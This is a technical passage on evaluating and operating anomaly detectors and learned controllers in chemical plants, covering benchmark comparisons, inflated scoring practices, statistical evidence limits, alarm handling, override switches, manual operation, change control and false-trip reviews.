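In October 2026, Blakely, of Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, published the comparison mentioned earlier between a simulator and real equipment. He ran 11 detectors on the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 53 channels of measurements and commands, and on a test facility that circulates liquid sodium, which has 143. Four were classical statistical methods, such as principal component analysis (PCA), and two were neural networks. The other five looked for changes in the dependencies or causal links between channels.

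Blakely designed nine disturbances to represent cyberattacks, although several resemble ordinary faults. He applied them to recordings from both plants and scaled them to each plant's own instruments. The simulator lacked the equipment for two of them. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1 percent, or about three false alarms a day:

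| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, sodium loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, sodium loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several temperature sensors move together | – | 1.00 | – | 0.12 |
| Flow readings oscillate | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
| Small target changes that imitate an operator | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| A control loop becomes unstable | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related readings move together plausibly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
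| Sensors stay at a fixed abnormal value | – | 1.00 | – | 0.10 |
| Readings lose precision and gain noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Old readings replace live ones | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Slow drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

These results are for the second of four severity levels, where disturbances can go beyond the range of past operation but stay within the limits Blakely set for each channel.

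The classical detectors reached 1.00 on six of seven disturbances in the simulator and on seven of nine in the sodium loop. They scored much lower only on the oscillating flow. The neural detectors exceeded 0.10 on four of the nine real-plant disturbances, and two of those four values round to 0.10. Each figure is the best in its group, which favors the four classical detectors over the two neural ones, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

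All the detectors failed on replayed readings because they look for departures from normal data, and a replay is normal data that the same plant produced earlier. The values, the noise and the relationships between the replayed channels are all genuine. The readings may jump where the replay begins or ends, but only for a sample or two. On the column, a replay could show last week's steady level while liquid builds up. Engineers could expose it by checking a signal that the replay doesn't cover, such as a gauge on a separate cable, or by moving the outlet valve slightly to see whether the readings respond.

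One of the classical detectors failed in a different way when a sensor stuck at an abnormal value. It scores how fast readings change, using the difference between successive readings, the change in that difference and the recent variance. Suppose noise makes a healthy level transmitter read 50.0, 50.3 and 49.9, giving differences of 0.3 and −0.4. A transmitter frozen at 95 has differences of zero, so once the initial jump has passed, it gets a lower anomaly score than the healthy one.

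Blakely measured this with the *area under the ROC curve*, the chance that a disturbed sample scores higher than a normal one, where random guessing gives 0.5. On the frozen sensors, the change-based detector scored between 0.440 and 0.447, while PCA, which compares the values themselves, scored 1.0000. With a constant offset, which also leaves the differences between readings unchanged, the change-based detector scored 0.500 on the sodium loop. Engineers who combine detectors should therefore make sure that they don't all measure the same property.

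Blakely had expected the detectors to fail more broadly than they did. In slides from April, *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely (2026) hypothesized that his five main types of detector, however carefully tuned, would be insensitive to disturbances in which no single reading looks wrong. The eight detectors he planned to use at that point did not include PCA. By October he had added PCA and two other classical methods, and the classical group caught most of the disturbances on the real loop.

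The study's detection rates are the share of samples flagged, not the share of disturbances detected. An hour of readings at 30-second intervals contains 120 samples, so a rate of 0.10 means about 12 flagged samples, which might be enough for an operator to notice. The neural detectors' low scores therefore don't prove that they would have missed a disturbance entirely.

The disturbances were also synthetic. Blakely added them to recordings, so no controller responded to a false command or reading, and none of the simulated attackers adapted to the detector. The test data, like the thresholds, came from the detectors' training period. Neural networks can fit their training data more closely than simple methods, so the overlap may have affected the two kinds of detector differently.

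Of the 2,796 segments of data from the sodium loop, 96.4 percent came from steady operation, and none came from a start-up, a shutdown or a period of trouble. Blakely expects learned models to do better than classical ones at plants that often change state, but he can't test that with this data. The sodium loop also differs from the chemical simulator in many ways besides being real, so the study can't isolate the effect of simulation.

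The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator to the real loop better than their scores did. At the 0.1 percent limit, about 22 percent of detector pairs swapped places between the two. The simulator was therefore somewhat useful for choosing candidates, though the agreement in ranking was not statistically significant in every version of the analysis. It poorly predicted how often a chosen detector would catch a disturbance on the real loop.

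### Thirty methods on a pilot plant

Researchers relied on simulators for so long partly because chemical companies keep their data secret. Wagner, Hartung and colleagues (2025) published *NoBOOM*, which they describe as the first collection of real chemical-process data for anomaly detection. It includes labeled data from a running BASF process and from laboratory and pilot plants. They could not share every detail of the BASF process, so the smaller plants are more useful for working out why a detector failed. TuLAUT's *NoBOOM* page links to the data and the code.

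Hartung and colleagues used the part of this collection closest to the example column. The data come from a small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany, with two columns and 34 sensors and actuators, whose readings were recorded every 30 seconds. The anomalies include clogging, unstable levels, instrument failures and operating errors. Some occurred naturally, and staff caused others deliberately.

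The June 2026 benchmark compared 26 deep-learning methods and 4 simpler ones. Its main measure is the *F1 score*, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged data that is really anomalous, with *recall*, the share of anomalous data that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It also reports the *area under the precision–recall curve*, which summarises the same tradeoff over all thresholds. The table adds figures from the score tables that Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) published as supporting information:

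| Data | Average F1 | Best F1 | Average precision–recall area | Anomalous share of test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee Eastman simulator | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.906 | – |
| Pilot plant, butanol and water | 0.538 | 0.624 | 0.376 | 41% |
| Pilot plant, ethers | 0.629 | 0.718 | 0.491 | 36% |
| Pilot plant, water | 0.428 | 0.531 | 0.216 | 25% |

Across the three pilot-plant data sets, the average F1 was 0.532 and the average area under the precision–recall curve was 0.361. With the ordinary version of the second measure, random scores reach an area about equal to the anomalous share of the data, which is 0.41 for butanol and 0.25 for water. The average method scored below that on both. This comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version that compares overlapping periods of time, but it gives little reason to connect an average method to a feed valve.

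Hartung and colleagues attribute the drop to the pilot plant's faults, which develop gradually, its controllers, which compensate for the faults, and its sensors, which are 5 to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones. In the simulator, a fault usually begins as a sudden step and lasts for the rest of the run. That makes the task so easy that even an untrained neural network scored above 0.93 in an earlier study they cite.

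The ranking of methods also changed. A neural network that forecasts the next readings had the best average F1 on the pilot-plant data but came 28th of 30 on the simulator. A company that shortlisted methods using the simulator would have discarded it. Blakely found more agreement between his two plants, possibly because he applied the same disturbances to both, while Hartung and colleagues compared different faults.

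The two studies also seem to reach different conclusions about neural networks. Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning outperforms simple methods on real data, with a best average F1 of 0.624 compared with 0.562. But the 0.624 is an average of the best deep-learning score on each data set, and those scores came from two different methods, while the 0.562 is the average for a single simple method. The best single deep method averages 0.590, a lead of only 0.028. The simple methods also have the highest average area under the precision–recall curve of any group. Hartung and colleagues were more cautious in an abstract they posted in February 2026, where they wrote that simple techniques such as PCA often match or beat complex models.

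Tuning could explain part of the remaining difference. Hartung and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours of computing to tune and run each method, whereas Blakely used one fixed configuration for each detector. A sensible test for the column would compare any neural network with a simple statistical detector and require the network to perform better on the column's own data.

Hartung and colleagues removed start-ups and shutdowns from the pilot plant data, and they note that the most dangerous failures are unsafe to reproduce even at that scale. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about a real overfill during start-up, like the one at Texas City.

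### Scoring practices that inflate results

A detector's published score can greatly overstate how well it would perform in a plant. One common cause is *point adjustment*, a rule that counts a whole anomalous period as detected if the detector flags any sample in it. Suppose an overfill lasts 20 samples. A detector that flags one sample in ten at random has an 88 percent chance of flagging at least one of them, and the rule then credits it with all 20. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, reproduced an earlier finding that random scores can reach an F1 of about 0.89 under point adjustment.

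Researchers have since introduced stricter measures, but some of these reward repeated attempts. Lyu generated random scores for 250 data series and counted how often they reached at least 90 percent of the best result from six real detectors:

| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which gives credit for near misses | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 4% | 25% | 60% |
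| Area under the precision–recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Each series contained a single short anomaly. Random scores can easily rank one event highly by luck, and someone who reports only the best of many attempts will report that lucky result. The area under the precision–recall curve is harder to inflate this way because nearly all of a random detector's alarms are false when anomalies are rare. Developers often train a network several times from different starting values, so a buyer should ask how many versions they tried and how they chose the one they advertise.

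Choosing the threshold on the test data also inflates results. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series*, Krasnikov, Meitz and colleagues (2026) studied 118 working production machines of the same type. They trained autoencoders on normal runs and tested them on 46 other runs, 22 of which were anomalous. The best type of autoencoder reached an average F1 of 0.991, while isolation forest, a simpler method, reached 0.120.

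Krasnikov and colleagues picked each autoencoder's threshold after seeing how it performed on those same 46 runs. They say that the results are a best case and that the thresholds are not meant for deployment. Isolation forest's threshold, by contrast, was evidently not tuned for F1, because it scored far below the 0.65 that a detector would get by flagging all 46 runs (precision 22 ÷ 46, recall 1). Isolation forest also received only summary statistics for each run, while the autoencoders worked on the detailed sequence. The study shows that autoencoders can separate the two kinds of run on these machines, but it overstates their advantage.

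Nearly half of the test runs were anomalous, so high precision was much easier to reach than it would be on a column that is at risk of overfilling only once in ten years. Engineers should report false trips per year instead of precision, because that rate does not depend on how many hazards the test includes.

Wagner, Nair and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* that many measures also ignore delay. On the column, an overfill can go from the high-level alarm to damage in 12.5 minutes, so a detection after 15 minutes is a missed hazard even if the scoring program counts it as a success. Parrino and colleagues handled this well by giving credit for warnings up to three days before a reactor shutdown and none for warnings afterwards.

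### How much evidence is enough

Suppose the detector catches every overfill in a test. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n independent overfills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives a 95 percent upper limit. After T years without a false trip, the equivalent limit is 3 ÷ T false trips per year.

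| Claim about the detector | Evidence needed, with no errors | Time on the example column |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% of overfills | 30 overfills | 300 years |
| Misses fewer than 1% of overfills | 300 overfills | 3,000 years |
| Makes less than one false trip in 10 years | 30 plant-years | 30 years |
| Makes less than one false trip in 20 years | 60 plant-years | 60 years |

A company can gather 30 plant-years of data by running the detector on ten similar columns for three years, without giving it control over them. Using old recordings is faster, but works only if the detector was not trained on them and the instruments have not changed much since. A single false trip raises the requirement from 30 plant-years to about 47. Columns on the same site provide less evidence than the same number on separate sites, because one power dip can disturb them all.

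One year without a false trip on one column shows only that the rate is probably below three a year. At $205,000 for each false shutdown, the average loss could still be more than $600,000 a year. The company can keep counting false trips after the model goes live, but retraining creates a new version, and the old version's record is not direct evidence about the new one.

Samples are independent only if they come from separate events. Parrino and colleagues' 20 shutdowns fell into six periods. A detector that caught all six could still miss up to 39 percent of such periods. This limit comes from the exact formula, because the approximation is too rough for so few cases. Treating the 20 shutdowns as independent would make the limit appear to be 14 percent.

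Overlapping windows exaggerate the evidence much more. Blakely planned to cut 50 one-hour episodes into about 3,500 windows of 25 minutes, with neighbouring windows sharing about 96 percent of their data. If a detector flagged every window, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its miss rate at 0.09 percent if the windows were treated as 3,500 independent trials, but at 6 percent if each episode counted as one trial. He therefore based his significance tests on the 50 episodes.

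The column will never have 300 real overfills, so evidence about missed hazards has to come mainly from simulation. A computer can quickly simulate 300 overfills with different feed rates, liquids, temperatures and sensor faults. But the resulting limit of 1 percent applies only to the kinds of overfill in the simulator. If one real overfill in 50 has a cause that nobody simulated, and the detector misses all of those, its real miss rate is at least 2 percent, however many simulations it passes. Accident reports and records from similar plants are the best sources of causes to add to the simulator.

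The engineer also has to set the size of the test and the pass mark in advance. A detector that misses 10 percent of overfills has a 4 percent chance of catching 30 in a row. If the developers may try three times with new cases, that chance rises to 12 percent. A good detector that misses only 2 percent of overfills passes the 30-case test just 55 percent of the time. Allowing one miss in 46 cases gives the same 95 percent assurance that the miss rate is below 10 percent, and the good detector then passes 77 percent of the time.

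The 10 percent claim is the realistic one for the column. It matches the tenfold reduction in unanswered overfills the company needs, provided the detector shares no transmitter or valve with the safety system.

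## Operating the plant once the model is live

Testing estimates how often the detector is wrong. Once the detector is live, the harm from each error depends largely on the people running the plant. They have to respond to its alarms, decide when to stop trusting it and update it as the plant changes.

Suppose the example column's detector now reads its own radar level gauge. The detector alerts the operator at one score and stops the feed pump at a higher one. The three transmitters still serve the ordinary controller and the safety system, so the operator can check the detector against their readings.

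### Answering an alarm

The company should write down the response to a detector alarm before the first one sounds:

| Step | Who | Time | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control-room operator | 1 minute | Compares the radar level with the three transmitters |
| 2 | Control-room operator | 2 minutes | Compares the feed with the flows leaving the column, and checks the pressure |
| 3 | Field operator | Until the deadline | Checks the outlet valve and pump on site |
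| 4 | Control-room operator | At the deadline | Closes the feed if nobody has explained the alarm |
| 5 | Shift supervisor | Before the shift ends | Records the cause and decides whether the detector may still stop the pump |

The deadline depends on the level. Take L as the higher of the radar and transmitter readings, and allow the same two minutes as before to notice the alarm and close the feed. At the fastest possible rise, the time left for checking is:

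(100 − L) ÷ 2 − 2 minutes

That leaves the operator 23 minutes when the level is at 50 percent, 10.5 minutes at 75 percent and 3 minutes at 90 percent. A 15-minute field inspection is possible only if the level is at or below 66 percent. Halving the feed halves the fastest rise, which gives the operator more time and costs much less than a shutdown.

None of these checks uses the detector's score. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check a model's output this way, and they include human senses among the alternative sensors. For example, a field operator can hear whether the outlet pump is running.

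The operator should disable the detector's ability to stop the pump if the radar gauge fails its data checks or two scores in a row are missing. The detector can keep writing scores to the log, because engineers will need them to find the fault.

### How many alarms one operator can handle

Most plants take their alarm limits from the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682 or EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a group within the Institution of Chemical Engineers, combines their targets for one operator's console:

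| Measure | Target | Sub-optimal | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 (144 a day) | About 2 (288 a day) | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 | 20 | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Up to 2.5% | Over 2.5% |
| Share of all alarms that come from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | Up to 5% | Over 5% |

Some plants set looser limits. Emerson's *Alarm Management by Numbers* gives an example where the target is fewer than 288 alarms a day and action is required above 432.

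The IChemE Safety Centre expects an operator to need about ten minutes to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading recover. At ten minutes each, even alarms at the target rate would fill the whole day. The detector's 2.88 false alarms a day would take about 29 minutes, or 2 percent of the operator's time. exida's *Evaluating Alarm System Performance in a Multi Operator Control Room* describes one company that rates spending 4 percent of an operator's time on alarms as excellent, and the detector's false alarms alone would use half of that.

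Three more alarms a day would make up about 2 percent of a console's alarms at the target rate of 144 a day. That looks manageable, but it is twice the target for the ten most frequent alarms combined. If one operator looked after 50 vessels with similar detectors, their false alarms would use up the entire daily target.

Many control rooms already have too many alarms to add even one detector. Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system*, a software vendor's article, reports that 10,000 to 20,000 alarms a day are common in alarm systems that nobody has improved. At 10,000 a day, an alarm arrives about every nine seconds. A company in that position should fix its existing alarms first, because its operators are unlikely to notice the detector's alarms.

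An *alarm flood* begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. At ten minutes each, eleven alarms take almost two hours to handle, while the column can be damaged within 12.5 minutes of its high-level alarm. According to Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips*, operators can manage ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple. An anomaly score is not a simple alarm, because the operator still has to find the cause.

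The detector alone can also cause an alarm flood because its false positives tend to cluster. If the software announces every flagged score as a new alarm, an episode of 21 scores produces about 20 alarms in ten minutes. With 50 such episodes a year, the daily average would still be under three alarms, and the floods would take up only 0.1 percent of the time, so both measures would look acceptable. The software should announce each episode once and keep the alarm active until the score has stayed low for several minutes.

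### Over-reliance and dismissal

Operators can trust a detector so much that they stop watching for problems it has not flagged (*over-reliance*), or see so many false alarms that they ignore a correct one (*dismissal*). The IChemE Safety Centre treats a poor alarm rate in normal operation as an immediate sign that operators will doubt alarms and get used to ignoring them.

An invented calculation shows how much each habit could matter. Suppose an operator without a detector notices and stops 90 percent of overfills before the safety system has to act. The detector flags 90 percent of overfills, independently of what the operator notices:

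| Situation | Acts on a correct detector alarm | Notices an overfill the detector misses | Overfills the operator fails to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | – | – | 10% |
| Detector, operator as watchful as before | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| Dismissal | 80% | 90% | 19% |
| Both | 80% | 50% | 23% |

Over-reliance on the detector loses part of its benefit. Dismissing its alarms is worse in this example, because more overfills go unanswered than would without a detector. The calculation assumes that an operator who dismisses an alarm also explains away the other signs, as the pipeline staff at Marshall did.

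CISA and its partners warn about both problems but do not measure either, so a company should not assume its own operators are immune. In Kim's experiments, language models wrongly accepted some diagnostic advice and wrongly rejected other advice, but their error rates are weak evidence of how people would respond.

The company can get its own figures from a training simulator. Suppose 12 operators each face five overfills without a detector and five with a detector that gives no alarm, mixed at random with normal operation and false alarms. If they stop 54 of the 60 overfills without the detector and 42 of the 60 with it, their success rate falls from 90 to 70 percent. The margin of error on that 20-point drop is about 14 points, and it is larger if a few operators account for most of the misses. The company could measure how often operators dismiss correct alarms in a separate set of drills.

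Such drills probably underestimate both habits, because operators who know they are being tested watch more closely than they would on a quiet night after a year of false alarms. The company can also check its logs to see how long operators take to answer detector alarms and whether they open the flow and level displays before clearing an alarm.

### The override switch

An override switch lets an operator stop the model from acting. It is useful when the model is doing something visibly wrong, such as draining a column whose level is normal. It does not help with a hazard nobody has noticed. When a model wrongly treats an overfill as normal, the operator has no reason to use the switch, and using it would not close the feed. Protecting against the overfill requires an independent alarm or trip.

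Switching off the learned controller can create a hazard too. Suppose it has opened the column's outlet valve to 62 percent to handle a high feed, while the ordinary controller's last stored position is 50 percent. If the valve jumps to 50 percent when the operator presses the switch, the level starts to rise. The ordinary controller should therefore start from the valve's actual position. On the hypothetical reactor that needs constant cooling, a switch that also stopped the cooling pump could lead to a dangerous reaction within 12.5 minutes.

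Other equipment may depend on the model's output. If a soft sensor supplies a level reading to the controller, switching the sensor off may send the controller a zero. CISA and its partners recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them. Engineers can use this inventory to test switching the model off with each dependent part connected. The agencies also advise buyers to agree with vendors on when AI features can be disabled, and to ensure that the operator keeps control over disabling them.

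For the column's detector, being switched off has a measurable cost. By the earlier estimates, the column has an unanswered overfill once in 10,700 years with the detector and once in 1,070 years without it. If the detector is off for a fraction *f* of the time, the yearly rate is:

(1 − f) ÷ 10,700 + f ÷ 1,070

The company's limit of one in 10,000 years allows *f* to be at most about 0.8 percent, which is less than three days a year. Even that is too high if people mostly switch the detector off during start-ups, when overfills are more likely.

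Alarm systems already offer *shelving*, which lets an operator suppress a nuisance alarm for a limited time before it returns automatically. A bypass of the detector's trip should also expire automatically, perhaps after eight hours, and appear on the screen while it is active. Three days of bypass time a year would then cover about eight bypasses. If the column needs more bypasses than that, the company should repair the detector or add other protection.

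### Running the plant by hand

Only 15 percent of industrial organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours, according to a survey presented on 10 November 2026 by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company (SANS, 2026). The OT Cyber Coalition cited the figure in its policy report of 17 November, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*. The IT Nerd (2026) took it from that report for *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*.

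SANS surveyed 696 industrial security practitioners and asked whether their critical processes could keep producing safely in manual mode, without the central control system, for more than 48 hours (Zorz, 2026, *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*). Fifteen percent said they were fully capable and 34 percent partially capable, while 40 percent did not know. The 85 percent who did not report full capability would therefore not necessarily fail.

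The answers are also self-assessments, and Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, notes that the survey was sponsored by seven vendors, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. The figure is much higher in an excerpt from a SANS survey of water utilities, where 61 percent of facilities had tested and confirmed that they can run manually without the usual control-room workstations. The excerpt mentions no minimum duration, which may explain part of the difference.

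More importantly, the 15 percent figure is for losing the whole central control system. The ordinary controller, the screens and the alarms all remain if the column's operator switches off a learned controller. Running without the model should be far easier than what SANS asked about, provided the ordinary controller still works and the staff still know how to use it.

Full manual operation is much harder. Suppose the feed exceeds the flows leaving the column by 10 percent of the normal feed rate, or 21 kilograms a minute. The level then rises by 0.2 points a minute and is 5 points above its target after 25 minutes. An operator with ten similar loops would have to adjust a valve every two and a half minutes, or about 1,150 times in 48 hours, while also answering alarms.

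Operators lose the skill of running the plant by hand if a model always does the work. Staff shortages add to the problem. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a third of SANS's respondents are deploying AI or automation to make up for them. Companies that replace workers this way have fewer people to turn valves when the automation fails.

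SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. Only 29 percent of organisations test that often, and 16 percent have never formally tested. In the separate survey of security leaders, 83 percent required office IT security staff to join their drills, but only 58 percent required plant managers and front-line operators to. Each crew could run the column with the learned controller off for one steady shift a month, and practise full manual control on the simulator.

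### Controlling changes

A test result applies to the plant as it was during the test. Even a routine repair can invalidate it:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced transmitter | A new range makes a half-full column read 75 percent | Scaling from the instrument to the model, and the limits of the data checks |
| New units | The model receives 1.5, meaning metres, where it expects 50 percent | Every calculation, alarm and trip that uses the reading |
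| New product | The liquid has another density, and normal temperatures change | Density setting, false-alarm threshold, and simulated overfills with the new liquid |
| Retrained model | The new version misreads cases that the old one handled correctly | Paired faults and hazards, recordings of past false trips, and a trial without authority |

Someone other than the person who made the change should approve it, and the detector should not be able to stop the pump until the tests are complete. For a new alarm threshold, the IChemE Safety Centre suggests a simple first test in which engineers take the past month's or year's alarms and work out how they would have looked with the change.

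Frequent retraining leaves little time to gather evidence about each version. If a version runs for one month on one column without a false trip, the company can conclude by the rule of three only that its false-trip rate is probably below 36 a year. If the company retrains every month, it never learns more than that about any version from live operation. It should therefore retrain when the model has become measurably worse, rather than every month.

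Some changes come from the vendor. CISA and its partners recommend requiring vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The company should also block automatic updates so that a new version cannot run before anyone has tested it.

### Drifting sensor or outdated model?

When a model's estimate and a sensor reading slowly diverge, engineers have to find out which is wrong before retraining the model. Retraining can fix an outdated model, but it is the wrong response to a drifting sensor.

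A third measurement usually settles the question. For the column's level, engineers can compare the transmitters, the soft sensor that estimates the level from temperatures and pressures, and the radar gauge:

| Transmitters | Soft sensor | Radar | Likely cause | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 60 | Drifting transmitters or a wrong density setting | Check the density, then recalibrate |
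| 50 | 60 | 50 | Outdated soft sensor, or a fault in one of its inputs | Check the inputs before retraining |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | Soft sensor trained on the transmitters' error, or a faulty radar gauge | Measure the level another way |

In the second case, if the error appears with a new product and disappears when the plant returns to the old one, the model probably lacks training data for the new product. An error that stays the same with every product points to a faulty temperature or pressure sensor, though fouling inside the column can also cause a lasting error. A technician should test the sensors before anyone blames the model. In the third case, a clean sight glass would be enough.

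Engineers should freeze retraining as soon as an unexplained difference appears, and exclude data going back to the last check that found the transmitters correct. Suppose a technician found them correct on 1 May and reading 6 points low on 1 June. The error could have started on any day in between, so all of May's level readings are unsuitable as training data unless the radar record shows when it began.

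CISA and its partners also advise companies to continuously refine their models with new plant data. That is reasonable for a model that only gives advice and has verified inputs, but for a detector that can stop a pump, it is safer to follow ISO/IEC's warning against models that keep learning in service.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

If a new version performs badly, the company may want to restore the old one. That takes more than the model file, because the model's scores also depend on the software that cleans the readings, the scaling, the density setting and the thresholds. Restoring all the old settings can also cause errors if the equipment has changed. For example, the company might replace its 3-metre transmitters with 2-metre ones and update the scaling at the same time as the model. If engineers then restore the old model and its old settings, the scaling no longer matches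 the transmitters, and a half-full column reads 75 percent again.

A rollback could follow these steps:

1. Withdraw the model's authority and confirm that the ordinary controls and the safety system are working.
2. Restore the old model with its matching software, and check every setting against the instruments now installed.
3. Replay a stored recording and confirm that the scores match those the old version produced originally.
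4. Test the signal from the detector to the pump.
5. Compare live scores with the independent measurements for a day before restoring authority.

SANS similarly notes that reloading a server image after a cyberattack does not validate the control logic, alarm limits or interlocks. Sometimes no earlier version is suitable, such as when the plant has since switched to a product the old model was never trained on. The company then has to run the plant without the model, and the three-day limit on the column's detector starts to matter.

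### Reviewing false trips and near misses

In a running plant, real overfills are so rare that near misses are the best evidence about missed hazards. A *near miss* is a hazard that the model misread or the staff dismissed, but that another layer of protection or a late response stopped. To find near misses that the detector didn't flag, engineers should check whether the detector had flagged the rise before each genuine high-level alarm.

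The review needs sensor readings recorded before any clipping or smoothing. Storing 50 signals every second, at 8 bytes each, takes about 13 gigabytes a year, so there is little reason to delete them. CISA and its partners also recommend logging a model's inputs, outputs and timestamps under an identity separate from those of human users and other machines. Otherwise, investigators may not know whether the operator or the model stopped a pump.

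For each event, the review should answer the same questions:

| Question | Evidence to save |
|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | Raw and cleaned readings from the day before until the restart |
| Which model was running? | Version, thresholds, settings and recent changes |
| What was the true state of the column? | Transmitters, flow balance and field observations |
| What did people see and do? | Alarm log, screen history and interviews during the same shift |
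| What will change? | A named person, a deadline and a test that would have caught the error |

Suppose the detector stops the pump with a score of 15.6, just above its limit of 15.2. The radar gauge shows 64 percent, but all three transmitters show 50 and the flows balance. The engineers rerun the event with the radar reading replaced by 50, and the score drops to 10.3. They then run the original readings through the previous version of the model, which gives a score of 15.5. The false radar reading therefore caused the trip, and a rollback would not have prevented it. If the previous version had given a score of only 12, the retraining would have been the more likely cause.

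The engineers should then repair the radar gauge, add a check that compares it with the transmitters, and replay the event to see whether the pump keeps running. They should also replay simulated overfills in which the radar is right and the transmitters are stuck, since the new check could block a necessary trip. Both sets of recordings belong in the tests for every later version.

The review should also ask whether the detector should still be allowed to trigger shutdowns on its own. If its true rate is one false trip in 20 years, the chance of two or more in a single year is only about 1 in 830. After a second false trip within a year, the company should assume that its estimate of the rate was wrong and return the detector to an advisory role until new tests support a better estimate.
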